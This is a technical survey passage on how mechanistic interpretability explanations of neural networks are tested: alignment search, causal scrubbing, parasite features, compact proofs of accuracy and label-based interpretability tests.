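Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own neurons. Suppose the adding network stores $s$ along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ along (0.8, −0.6), so that its two neurons are

$$n_1 = 0.6s + 0.8c, \qquad n_2 = 0.8s - 0.6c,$$

and the output is $1.4n_1 + 0.2n_2$. On the base input the neurons are (4.2, 0.6), and on the source input they are (11, 3). Swapping the first neuron alone gives an output of 15.52, and swapping the second alone gives 6.48. Neither is the predicted 12. If the researcher instead swaps the component along (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the other component alone, the neurons become (7.8, 5.4) and the output is 12.

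Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. The network and the algorithm stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts a rotation of the activations, which is one kind of alignment map, until swapping the chosen coordinates gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. A later version, boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap. With DAS, researchers don't have to guess where a variable is. Stanford AI Lab calls the need to guess a clear limitation of the earlier method. But the training maximises agreement with the claimed algorithm, and the researcher then cites that agreement as evidence for the claim.

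### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers usually swap in a different value and check for a specific change in the output. They can also swap in a value that should be equivalent and check that the output stays the same. In the adding network, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 8) both have $a + b = 3$. Running the network on the first input with the neuron's activation from the second leaves the output at 6 if the neuron holds $a + b$, but changes it to 10 if the neuron holds $b + c$.

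Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety organisation, makes every such swap that a hypothesis permits, all in the same run. The researcher writes the network as a graph of computations and the hypothesis as a smaller graph of features. Each node in the smaller graph corresponds to one in the network, and any other part of the network counts as unimportant. The procedure then works backwards from the output:

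1. Draw a reference input at random.
2. For each important part feeding the current node, draw another input that has the same value of the feature this part supposedly represents.
3. Compute that part's activation by applying steps 2 to 4 to it, with the new input as its reference.
4. Take the activations of all the unimportant parts feeding the node from one random input, and compute the node.
5. At the output, record the loss. Repeat with many reference inputs and compare the average with the original network's loss.

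For example, a hypothesis might be that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second number is, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. On the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both inputs. It can take an unimportant part's activation from any input.

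Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They scored the result so that 100% was the original model's loss and 0% was the loss with randomly shuffled labels. The hypothesis had three parts:

- Claim 1: three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening one, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.
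- Claim 2: the first two heads get their information from the first position, where an earlier head has written the proportion of opening brackets.
- Claim 3: the third head reads from every position whether the depth, counted from the right, is negative there.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the performance, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. The score fell because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which give errors more chances to show. Testing the full hypothesis combined activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run. A vague hypothesis can score higher than a detailed one just because it permits fewer swaps, so their scores are not directly comparable.

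The second case was a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLPs. Its induction heads predict B after A if "A B" appeared earlier. In the standard account, an earlier head records at each position which token came just before, and the induction head attends to positions where that token matches the current one. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction is likely to help. In a revised hypothesis, the induction head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive more information from the first layer, and three heads that attend to repeats of the current token were treated as a special case. This version recovered 86%.

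### False hypotheses that survive scrubbing

Redwood Research lists several ways in which a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can pass the test. In the simplest case, two features always occur together. If the capitalised words in the data are exactly the names, a capital-letter detector will pass as a name detector, because both hypotheses permit the same swaps. For a similar reason, scrubbing can show which inputs the network treats alike, but not which activation stands for which value of a feature.

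Scrubbing can fail to reveal that a hypothesis is incomplete when a part that inhibits the behaviour cancels out another omitted part. Suppose a rule of thumb adds 4 to the right answer's score, an inhibiting part subtracts 1 and a third part adds 1. A hypothesis that includes only the rule of thumb omits two real parts, but if scrubbing removes their contributions, the total is still 4. This is most likely when the data contains only cases where the rule works, because the inhibiting part only lowers the right answer's score in those cases.

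The third case comes from resampling two linked activations separately. For example, two unwanted noise terms might always have the same value, either +1 or −1. Their sum is then 2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If the hypothesis ignores the link, scrubbing draws the terms independently, and the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed network may then do better because the hypothesis left out the link. To fix this, Redwood Research proposes an adversary who makes the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most.

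Scrubbing can also reject or fail to test good hypotheses. It allows a swap only if the feature's values are exactly equal, which is awkward for a continuous quantity such as brightness. It also needs other inputs in the data with the same value, and there may be none for a very specific feature.

Some of the authors later became more doubtful about the whole enterprise. One commented a few months after publication, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", but said a score around 95% would have suggested a basically correct explanation. In a later comment, written as a review, Buck Shlegeris still thought the measure was the most reasonable one available, but had concluded that very faithful explanations of non-toy models were infeasible and that researchers should judge work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that people had used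 scrubbing with some success on tiny models, and that an account of how one such model does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

### Checking each step of the algorithm

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) borrow a step-by-step check from the analysis of computer programs. They split the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. At each step, an abstraction function $\alpha$ translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and a concretisation function $\gamma$ translates symbols back into activations. In the adding network, $\alpha$ would read the neuron and return "$s$ is 3", and $\gamma$ would turn that statement into an activation that the later steps can use.

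An explanation must satisfy four axioms, each with a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$ on inputs drawn from the chosen distribution:

| Axiom | Test at step $i$ |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the explanation from the input through step $i$. Its symbols match those that $\alpha$ reads from the network. |
| Component equivalence | Give step $i$ of the explanation the symbols read from the network just before it. Its result matches the network's next symbols. |
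| Prefix replaceability | Run the explanation through step $i$, translate the result with $\gamma$ and let the network finish. The output is unchanged. |
| Component replaceability | Replace only step $i$ of the network with the explanation's version. The output is unchanged. |

The prefix axioms matter because small errors can build up. If each of three steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, every step passes the component test with $\epsilon = 0.05$. But if the errors are independent and never cancel, the whole explanation is right on only $0.95^3$, or about 86%, of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues note that an analysis of modular addition by Neel Nanda and colleagues gave evidence similar to what the two component axioms require, but not the evidence that the prefix axioms require.

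Their own example is a two-layer transformer that solves the logic problem 2-SAT. Given a list of clauses, each containing two conditions, the transformer must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause. For instance, "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" are both satisfied if $x_0$ is true and the other two variables are false. The transformer correctly answered 99.76% of test problems with ten clauses and up to five variables.

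The attention patterns suggested that the first layer works as a parser. At the second condition of each clause, the head attends mainly to that condition and the one before it, so the clause's contents end up in one place. The second layer reads from those places, but the researchers couldn't tell from attention patterns alone what it does with the clauses, so they trained decision trees to describe it. They concluded that the network tries out possible assignments of the five variables, of which there are only 32. They then tested this account against the axioms by counting how often each axiom held on test inputs and calculating confidence intervals.

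These tests need no labels and little compute, but their results depend on $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. If $\alpha$ is complicated enough to solve the problem itself, a match between its symbols and the explanation's is weak evidence about the network. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### The triviality theorem

Philosophers faced the same difficulty long before interpretability research. Geiger and colleagues describe early accounts on which a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches its state changes to the computation's. Many philosophers concluded from "triviality arguments" that this was too permissive, since almost any system could count as implementing a computation under a sufficiently contrived mapping.

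Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for neural networks. If the alignment map may be any invertible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The result covers interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do, and it rests on five assumptions:

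- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- For every possible output, some setting of each layer's activations produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
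- The network solves the task.

The second assumption can fail, but the researchers prove that it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail too, though in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every token.

The proof builds the map in two stages. It first gives every input its own value on every coordinate, which is possible because there are only countably many inputs, and so countably many activations, but uncountably many real numbers. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, so each variable the algorithm needs can be decoded from the coordinate assigned to it.

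A swap then combines coordinates from different inputs into a pattern that no single input produces. We can still choose which activations the map assigns to this pattern. Suppose the pattern takes the variable from (4, 5, 7) and everything else from (1, 2, 3). If the claimed algorithm adds $a$ and $b$ first, the required output is 12, so we map the pattern to unused activations from which the network outputs 12. If the claimed algorithm adds $b$ and $c$ first, we map it to activations that give 13. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and there are always enough unused ones to keep the map invertible. Either algorithm therefore passes on every pair, because the map acts as a lookup table containing the answers.

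A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. Their claimed algorithm for the IOI task has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the recipient. They aligned the algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using an invertible neural network as the alignment map and training it on a million different interventions.

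The alignment reached 100% IIA on models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they don't even satisfy the theorem's last assumption. They only preserved enough information about the sentence for the map to learn to compute the name order and move the activations to wherever they would produce the right name. So 100% IIA with an unrestricted map is not, on its own, evidence that a language model uses the algorithm.

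Flexible maps can also hide real distinctions. In a small network trained on the comparison task described earlier (whether two equality checks agree), rotations found the equality variables easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. The flexible map removed nearly all the differences between layers. On another logic task, rotations gave different scores to two rival algorithms, while the flexible map gave both almost perfect scores in most settings. However, an algorithm that copies the first input into a variable scored around 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the invertible network having too little capacity.

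### Charging for complexity, and testing on new names

One reply is to count a complicated map against the explanation. The training history of the 410-million-parameter model suggests that a map's complexity is informative, because simpler maps worked as the model got better at the task. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

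There is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, for example to decide whether a two-layer map with 100% IIA is better evidence than a rotation with 90%. Sutter and colleagues compare this with an older dispute about probes. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting how much information it takes to describe the probe's predictions, but none of these proposals settled the dispute. Penalising complexity is probably most useful for comparing networks under the same map, such as a trained model and its randomised copy, because then nobody has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

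Another reply, with stronger evidence behind it, is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the complex map failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it remained perfect, and rotations did reasonably well. The 100% result on the random model therefore depended on reusing names from the map's training data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the map will generalise, since its lookup table needs complete information about the inputs and the network.

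A test on new names, words or numbers is therefore essential for any learned alignment. But passing it shows only that the map captures a regularity, not that the network connects an internal state to its output in the way the algorithm requires. Even quite simple maps can make that connection appear to exist when it doesn't.

### Restricting the map, and illusory subspaces

The most common reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This rules out the lookup table, and in the IOI experiment the scores of rotations followed the model's own ability much more closely than those of flexible maps. The justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. As evidence against it as a universal rule, Sutter and colleagues cite non-linear representations in recurrent networks and language models that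 arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A researcher who allows only rotations could miss a real variable of this kind. Some researchers restrict the map further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, uses linear maps that can't lengthen a vector.

Linear maps can also mislead in the opposite way, by finding a variable the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 dispute about this between Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. Makelov's group showed how a swap can create an illusion by combining a direction that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally dormant, and so doesn't distinguish the inputs.

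Suppose the first of two neurons is −1 on the base input and 1 on the source input, and no later computation depends on it. The second is 0 on both inputs, but would change the answer if it rose to 1. The activations are (−1, 0) on the base and (1, 0) on the source. Swapping either neuron alone leaves the answer unchanged. Swapping the component along the diagonal, halfway between the two neurons' axes, adds 1 to each neuron and gives (0, 1). The answer changes as if the network had stored the variable along the diagonal, but the swap has activated a pathway that neither input uses.

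Makelov's group considered such results unfaithful because they rely on a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network. Wu's group replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such a direction. If the activations were (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the variable would lie along the diagonal, even if only the second neuron affected later layers. The same swap would then give (1, 1), a state the network reaches without intervention. Wu's group seems right that relying on such a direction doesn't by itself make an alignment unfaithful. In these two examples, faithfulness depends on whether the second neuron varies with the variable when nobody intervenes.

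### Parasite features

That check can fail when the second direction is active in normal use. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as an alignment that links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that changes the output. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. An alignment map can connect this neuron to a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, so that swapping "man" for "woman" turns "is" into "are". The model then appears to choose between singular and plural verbs based on the subject's gender, although it never does.

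A rotation makes this harder than a general linear map does. Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", the number direction is −1 for both, and the verb becomes plural when the number value is above 0. With a rotation, swapping along any single direction in this plane can move at most half of the gender difference of 2 into the number direction. The number value then rises to at most 0, and the verb stays singular. A linear map that also stretches can move the whole difference, which raises the number value to 1 and makes the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form two groups that are tight and well separated enough relative to the distance the output has to move. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

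The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make a subject's gender control whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same method identified a plausible-looking variable for carrying the one in addition. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using only rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy on held-out sums.

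Three checks suggest that the carry variable was a parasite. When the researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional space, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. The two directions could line up for subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform. The researchers could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which no account of addition would predict. Deleting both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of dimensions.

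The deletion test is the least decisive of the three. The drop is small, though larger than the random deletions would suggest (their spread was 0.13 points), and other parts of the network may have compensated. Sutter and colleagues also have no formal definition of "causally unrelated", so someone still has to judge whether a link makes sense. That is easy for gender and verb number but harder for two quantities that are both part of addition.

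The absurd grammar rule suggests a control. Before accepting an alignment, a researcher can train the same kind of map, with the same data and effort, to align the network with an algorithm it almost certainly doesn't use. If that algorithm also passes on new inputs, a high IIA for the favoured algorithm is weak evidence, whether or not the map is linear.

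## Proving performance from the explanation

Swaps and ablations show what a network does on the inputs the tester tried. With an explanation, we can also prove how well the network does on every possible input, even when there are too many to test. For the network that returns the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, the proof has two cases. If $b$ is no larger than $a$, the hidden neuron's activation is 0 and the output is $a$. Otherwise the activation is $b - a$ and the output is $a + (b - a) = b$. The network is therefore right on every pair.

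Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made such proofs into a way of grading explanations. Their theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\left[f(l, M(t))\right] \ge b,$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ is its correct label, $D$ is the distribution they come from, $M(t)$ is the network's output and $f$ is a score. For accuracy, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so $b$ is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

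A proof consists of a program that computes $b$ from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy. The explanation helps the author decide which inputs the program can treat as one case and which parts of the network it can simplify. A false explanation can't push $b$ above the true accuracy, but it is likely to make $b$ low.

Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length, measured in arithmetic operations, and by its tightness, which is the proven lower bound $b$ divided by the true accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations, while a bound of 0% takes none. Checking half the inputs of a perfect network proves an accuracy of at least 50%. An explanation is useful only if it gives a tighter bound than checking inputs would with the same number of operations. *Evaluating Explanations*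 (2025) describes the method as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal-mechanistic explanation.

The length of a proof here means the work needed to check it, not to find it. This differs from description length, which is the amount of writing needed to state an explanation in full. Gross pointed out in an interview with Filan (2025), on episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, that a replacement with more parameters than the original network can still shorten a proof if the replacement needs less work on each input.

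Gross and colleagues call a proof a "pessimal ablation" because it must hold even for the replacement values that would do the most harm, not just for random ones as in causal scrubbing.

Even a perfect bound is only indirect evidence about the steps inside a network. Someone could prove the accuracy of the larger-of-two network by showing that its formula always equals the false rival, $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, and that the rival always equals the larger number. This proof gives as tight a bound as the direct one, so only its extra length is evidence against the rival.

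### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 such models from different random starts, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On (30, 30, 30, 31), the correct answer, 31, should get about 53% of the attention and the three 30s the other 47%. This margin is small, so a proof has to account for small disturbances.

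There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The first shortcut uses little of the explanation. Attention takes a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. To cover (5, 9, 40, 12), for example, the program checks sequences such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12), which keep the largest number and the last one and have at most one other value. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original sequence right. This reduces the number of cases from $64^4$ to the order of $64^3$, about 262,000. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

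Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Attention depends mainly on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence, so the program can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. It can also approximate some of the matrices instead of multiplying them out.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
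| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for adding worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the path around the attention head | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The reduction in computation is much larger for longer sequences. For sequences of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% for networks whose true accuracy was about 99.5%.

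### Why the bounds loosen

A proof becomes loose when it uses the worst case of each part separately, even though those worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is odd and nothing when it is even, and another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. The proof in the fourth row of the table omits a trick that handles such cases. The trick adds the second part's average for each largest number to the first part before taking the minimum, so only the variation around that average has to be bounded separately. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

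Small unexplained terms are harder to deal with. Suppose 100 of them each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the sum is usually around 1 in size, but if all the terms have the same sign, it is 10. With random signs, a right answer that leads by 5 will almost always stay ahead, but the proof can't count it as correct because it has to allow for the worst case.

This happened with the matrix that sets attention in the four-number networks. Its main component, which measures a number's size, is about 600 times as strong as the next one, and the rest has little effect in practice. But the matrix is a product of several others, and to avoid multiplying them out, Gross and colleagues approximated each one separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial.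 They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

A loose bound may therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right about everything except noise that happens to cancel. Gross and colleagues found that tighter bounds go with more faithful explanations when proof length is fixed. Among proofs that treat the attention matrix as a single component, the bounds were tighter for networks where that approximation was more accurate, though for the clearest case the relationship accounted for only 41% of the variation. Across proofs of different lengths, the relationship reverses, because using more of the explanation usually means simplifying more, which loosens the bound. Comparing two explanations by tightness is fair only if their proofs are about equally long.

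As with average circuit scores, an explanation can score very well by this measure without covering any of the network's mistakes, because explaining mistakes can't raise a lower bound on accuracy.

### Networks that combine permutations

Proofs have helped settle a disagreement between published explanations. The networks learn the operation of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. There are 14,400 possible inputs, and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

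Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights are built from the entries of one such family of matrices, and concluded that the network multiplies them. They didn't explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed a different algorithm for the same kind of network. In their account, a typical neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement moves a particular object to a particular place, leaving the neuron near zero. Otherwise, the neuron becomes active and raises the scores of rearrangements that don't make that move. This leaves open how active the neuron becomes, which matters because a weak response would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

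Stander's group tested their account with causal interventions and found no evidence against it. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the account, but the fact that they didn't was only weak evidence for it.

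Wu and colleagues then proposed a third account. For five objects, the main version uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Rearranging the objects rearranges the points, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners. The network has a neuron, or several that together act as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Changing the inputs only changes which pair plays which role, so the right answer's lead should be the same for all 14,400 inputs.

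To turn an explanation into a bound, their program does the following:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a minimum for the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. Find a maximum for how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

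If the lead is 5 and the differences could reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by as much as 6, the input doesn't count, even though the network may well get it right. Because of the symmetry, step 2 takes a single run of the idealised network.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-object task. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed a mean accuracy of 100%. The proof based on Stander's account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others.

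When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks didn't fit the new account. In some, certain pairs of points had no neuron, and in others, a direction that should have been the same for all pairs varied. The new account fitted 55 of the 100 networks, and for these the average guarantee was 91.7%. This average somewhat overstates how well the account works, because the researchers identified the exceptions after seeing the bounds. But the exceptions were visible in the weights, and nobody had noticed them until the proofs failed.

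The 0% result does not prove that Stander's account is false, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. They also show that a neuron's input weights fit their own account if and only if the weights have both properties that the two earlier groups found. The earlier groups were right about individual neurons but didn't explain how the neurons work together.

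The new account also explains a puzzle from the 2023 work. Two families of matrices have the same size, but networks learn one of them much more often. According to the new account, the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on how the proof was written.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation and a poor bound is only weak evidence against it, whereas the reverse holds for causal interventions in this case. It makes sense to use interventions to eliminate bad explanations with little effort, and proofs to confirm a good one where the network is small enough.

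### Proofs for larger networks

Until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe instead. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error after layer $l-1$, the error after layer $l$ is at most

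$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that arises because the features don't predict the layer's output exactly. If every layer could triple a difference, an error of 0.1 could grow to 8.1 after four layers, even with no new errors.

The researchers studied a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and obtained meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because the recipe handles features one at a time. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%.

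Checking every pair of features for interactions also takes a lot of computation. This crosscoder had 1,536 features, which make about 1.2 million pairs, but a dictionary of 10 million features would have about 50 trillion. Gross told Filan that the method might take no less computation than running the model on the whole dataset.

Other researchers prove narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), this approach and that of Gross and colleagues still work only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a readable program on a stated set of inputs. It also considers making this easier by installing the program as the circuit's attention mechanism, but the proof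 then applies to the altered network, not the original.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) has probably taken formal guarantees furthest towards language models. It studies sparse autoencoders and transcoders, mainly for GPT-2. For a given sentence, Ladner and Althoff take a region of activations around those produced by versions of the sentence with synonyms swapped in. They then prove a limit on how far the sparse autoencoder's or transcoder's output can be from the true output anywhere in that region.

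At an early layer, a typical sparse autoencoder reconstruction stayed within 1 of every true activation, which is about how much swapping synonyms changed the activations. The proven limits on this error were much worse in later layers. Deliberate searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so weak proofs were not the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced its error limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest when the wording changed. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, because swapping a single synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time.

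Each of these guarantees covers one layer, for inputs close to a chosen sentence. To combine them into a guarantee for the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls within the region they checked for the next. Their regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at the layer they retrained.

AI now does some of the proof writing. Ladner and Althoff used AI to formalise their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), AI agents generated proofs about what a one-layer attention network can compute. Lean checked the proofs, and a human expert checked that the formal statements meant what the researchers intended. These theorems describe what the architecture makes possible, not what a large trained model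 does.

AI help should make the method much less laborious. Gross told Filan that nearly all of a proof consists of bounding error terms, which is tedious but similar from one network to the next. AI help won't necessarily make the bounds tighter, though. If the errors can't be bounded with little computation, a computer-checked proof will still guarantee almost nothing.

One response is to give up the worst-case guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work of Gross and colleagues, now tries to estimate a network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on samples. ARC asks whether this estimate is closer to the truth than one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computing. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification.

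ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a 10-parameter network that finds the smaller of two numbers. From the weights alone, the researchers worked out that it makes about one error in 13,000, a rate that would take tens of thousands of samples to measure. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have tried hard to explain a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but they can explain only some of its neurons and can't yet account for the errors in their approximations.

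Random networks are easier to analyze than trained ones because the statistics of their weights are known in advance. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of wide, untrained networks more accurately than sampling does. ARC has not yet done the same for trained networks.

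## Checking that people can understand the parts

A computer can run every test described so far, and can even check the proofs. Testing whether an explanation is understandable requires a reader, or something that stands in for one, and it raises three separate questions:

1. Can people describe each part?
2. Does the description predict when the part acts, and what it does to the output?
3. Can a person follow how the parts work together?

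An explanation can make one aspect of a network understandable and leave another unclear. The description "active on the word 'lost'" tells readers when a feature is active, but it doesn't specify whether the feature makes "her" more or less likely as the next word. Someone who understands each of 150 parts may still not understand what they do together.

People can understand parts that aren't everyday concepts. Goh's example of an understandable numerical algorithm was SIFT, which finds distinctive points in an image. SIFT blurs the image by several different amounts, subtracts each version from the next, and keeps the points where the difference is larger or smaller than at every neighbouring point. It then describes the area around each point with 128 numbers, by dividing the area into 16 squares and measuring how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each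 square. Anyone who knows this can work out which square and direction the 57th number describes, though nobody could guess it from the number alone. SIFT therefore passes all three questions, although it consists entirely of arithmetic.

### Predicting activity from a label

The most common tests check whether a written label helps someone predict when a feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe the usual procedure:

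1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model some of those passages and ask it to write a short label.
3. Give the label and some new passages to a judge, usually another language model.
4. Compare the judge's predictions with the feature's real activity.

The judge's task varies. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score depends on how well the predicted activations match the real ones. Simulation takes a lot of computing and a capable judge. In detection, the judge only says whether anything in a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and says whether those are the ones that activate the feature.

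Suppose a feature responds to the days of the week. A judge given the label "Monday" would miss most of the active passages, while a judge given the label "dates" would wrongly accept passages that only mention months. Fuzzing can also expose a label that identifies the right topic but not the specific word. If a feature responds to "crown" in stories about royalty, the label "stories about royalty" may do well in detection, but a judge can't use it to decide whether "crown" or "queen" should be highlighted.

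Paulo and Belrose point out that all these tests are correlational. They show when a feature is active, but not how it affects the model's output. To test a claim about its effects, researchers change the feature's activation and check whether the label predicts how the output changes.

A more demanding test checks understandability and faithfulness together. The judge predicts the features' activations from their labels, and the researchers replace the real activations in the network with these predictions. If the labels captured everything that mattered, the network would perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results. So labels that are good enough for sorting passages can still leave out much of what the network uses.

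### Intruder detection

An understandable feature may score poorly on these tests because its label is poor. Paulo and Belrose also reject the assumption that an understandable feature's meaning must fit into a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if people can tell intuitively which examples activate it. Their test therefore uses no labels. A judge sees five short passages, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. The highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature in the four active passages, and random ones in the intruder. A judge who guesses would be right 20% of the time.

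They tested 56 features from sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and acted as the human judges themselves. Their average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% on passages where the features were most active. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven.

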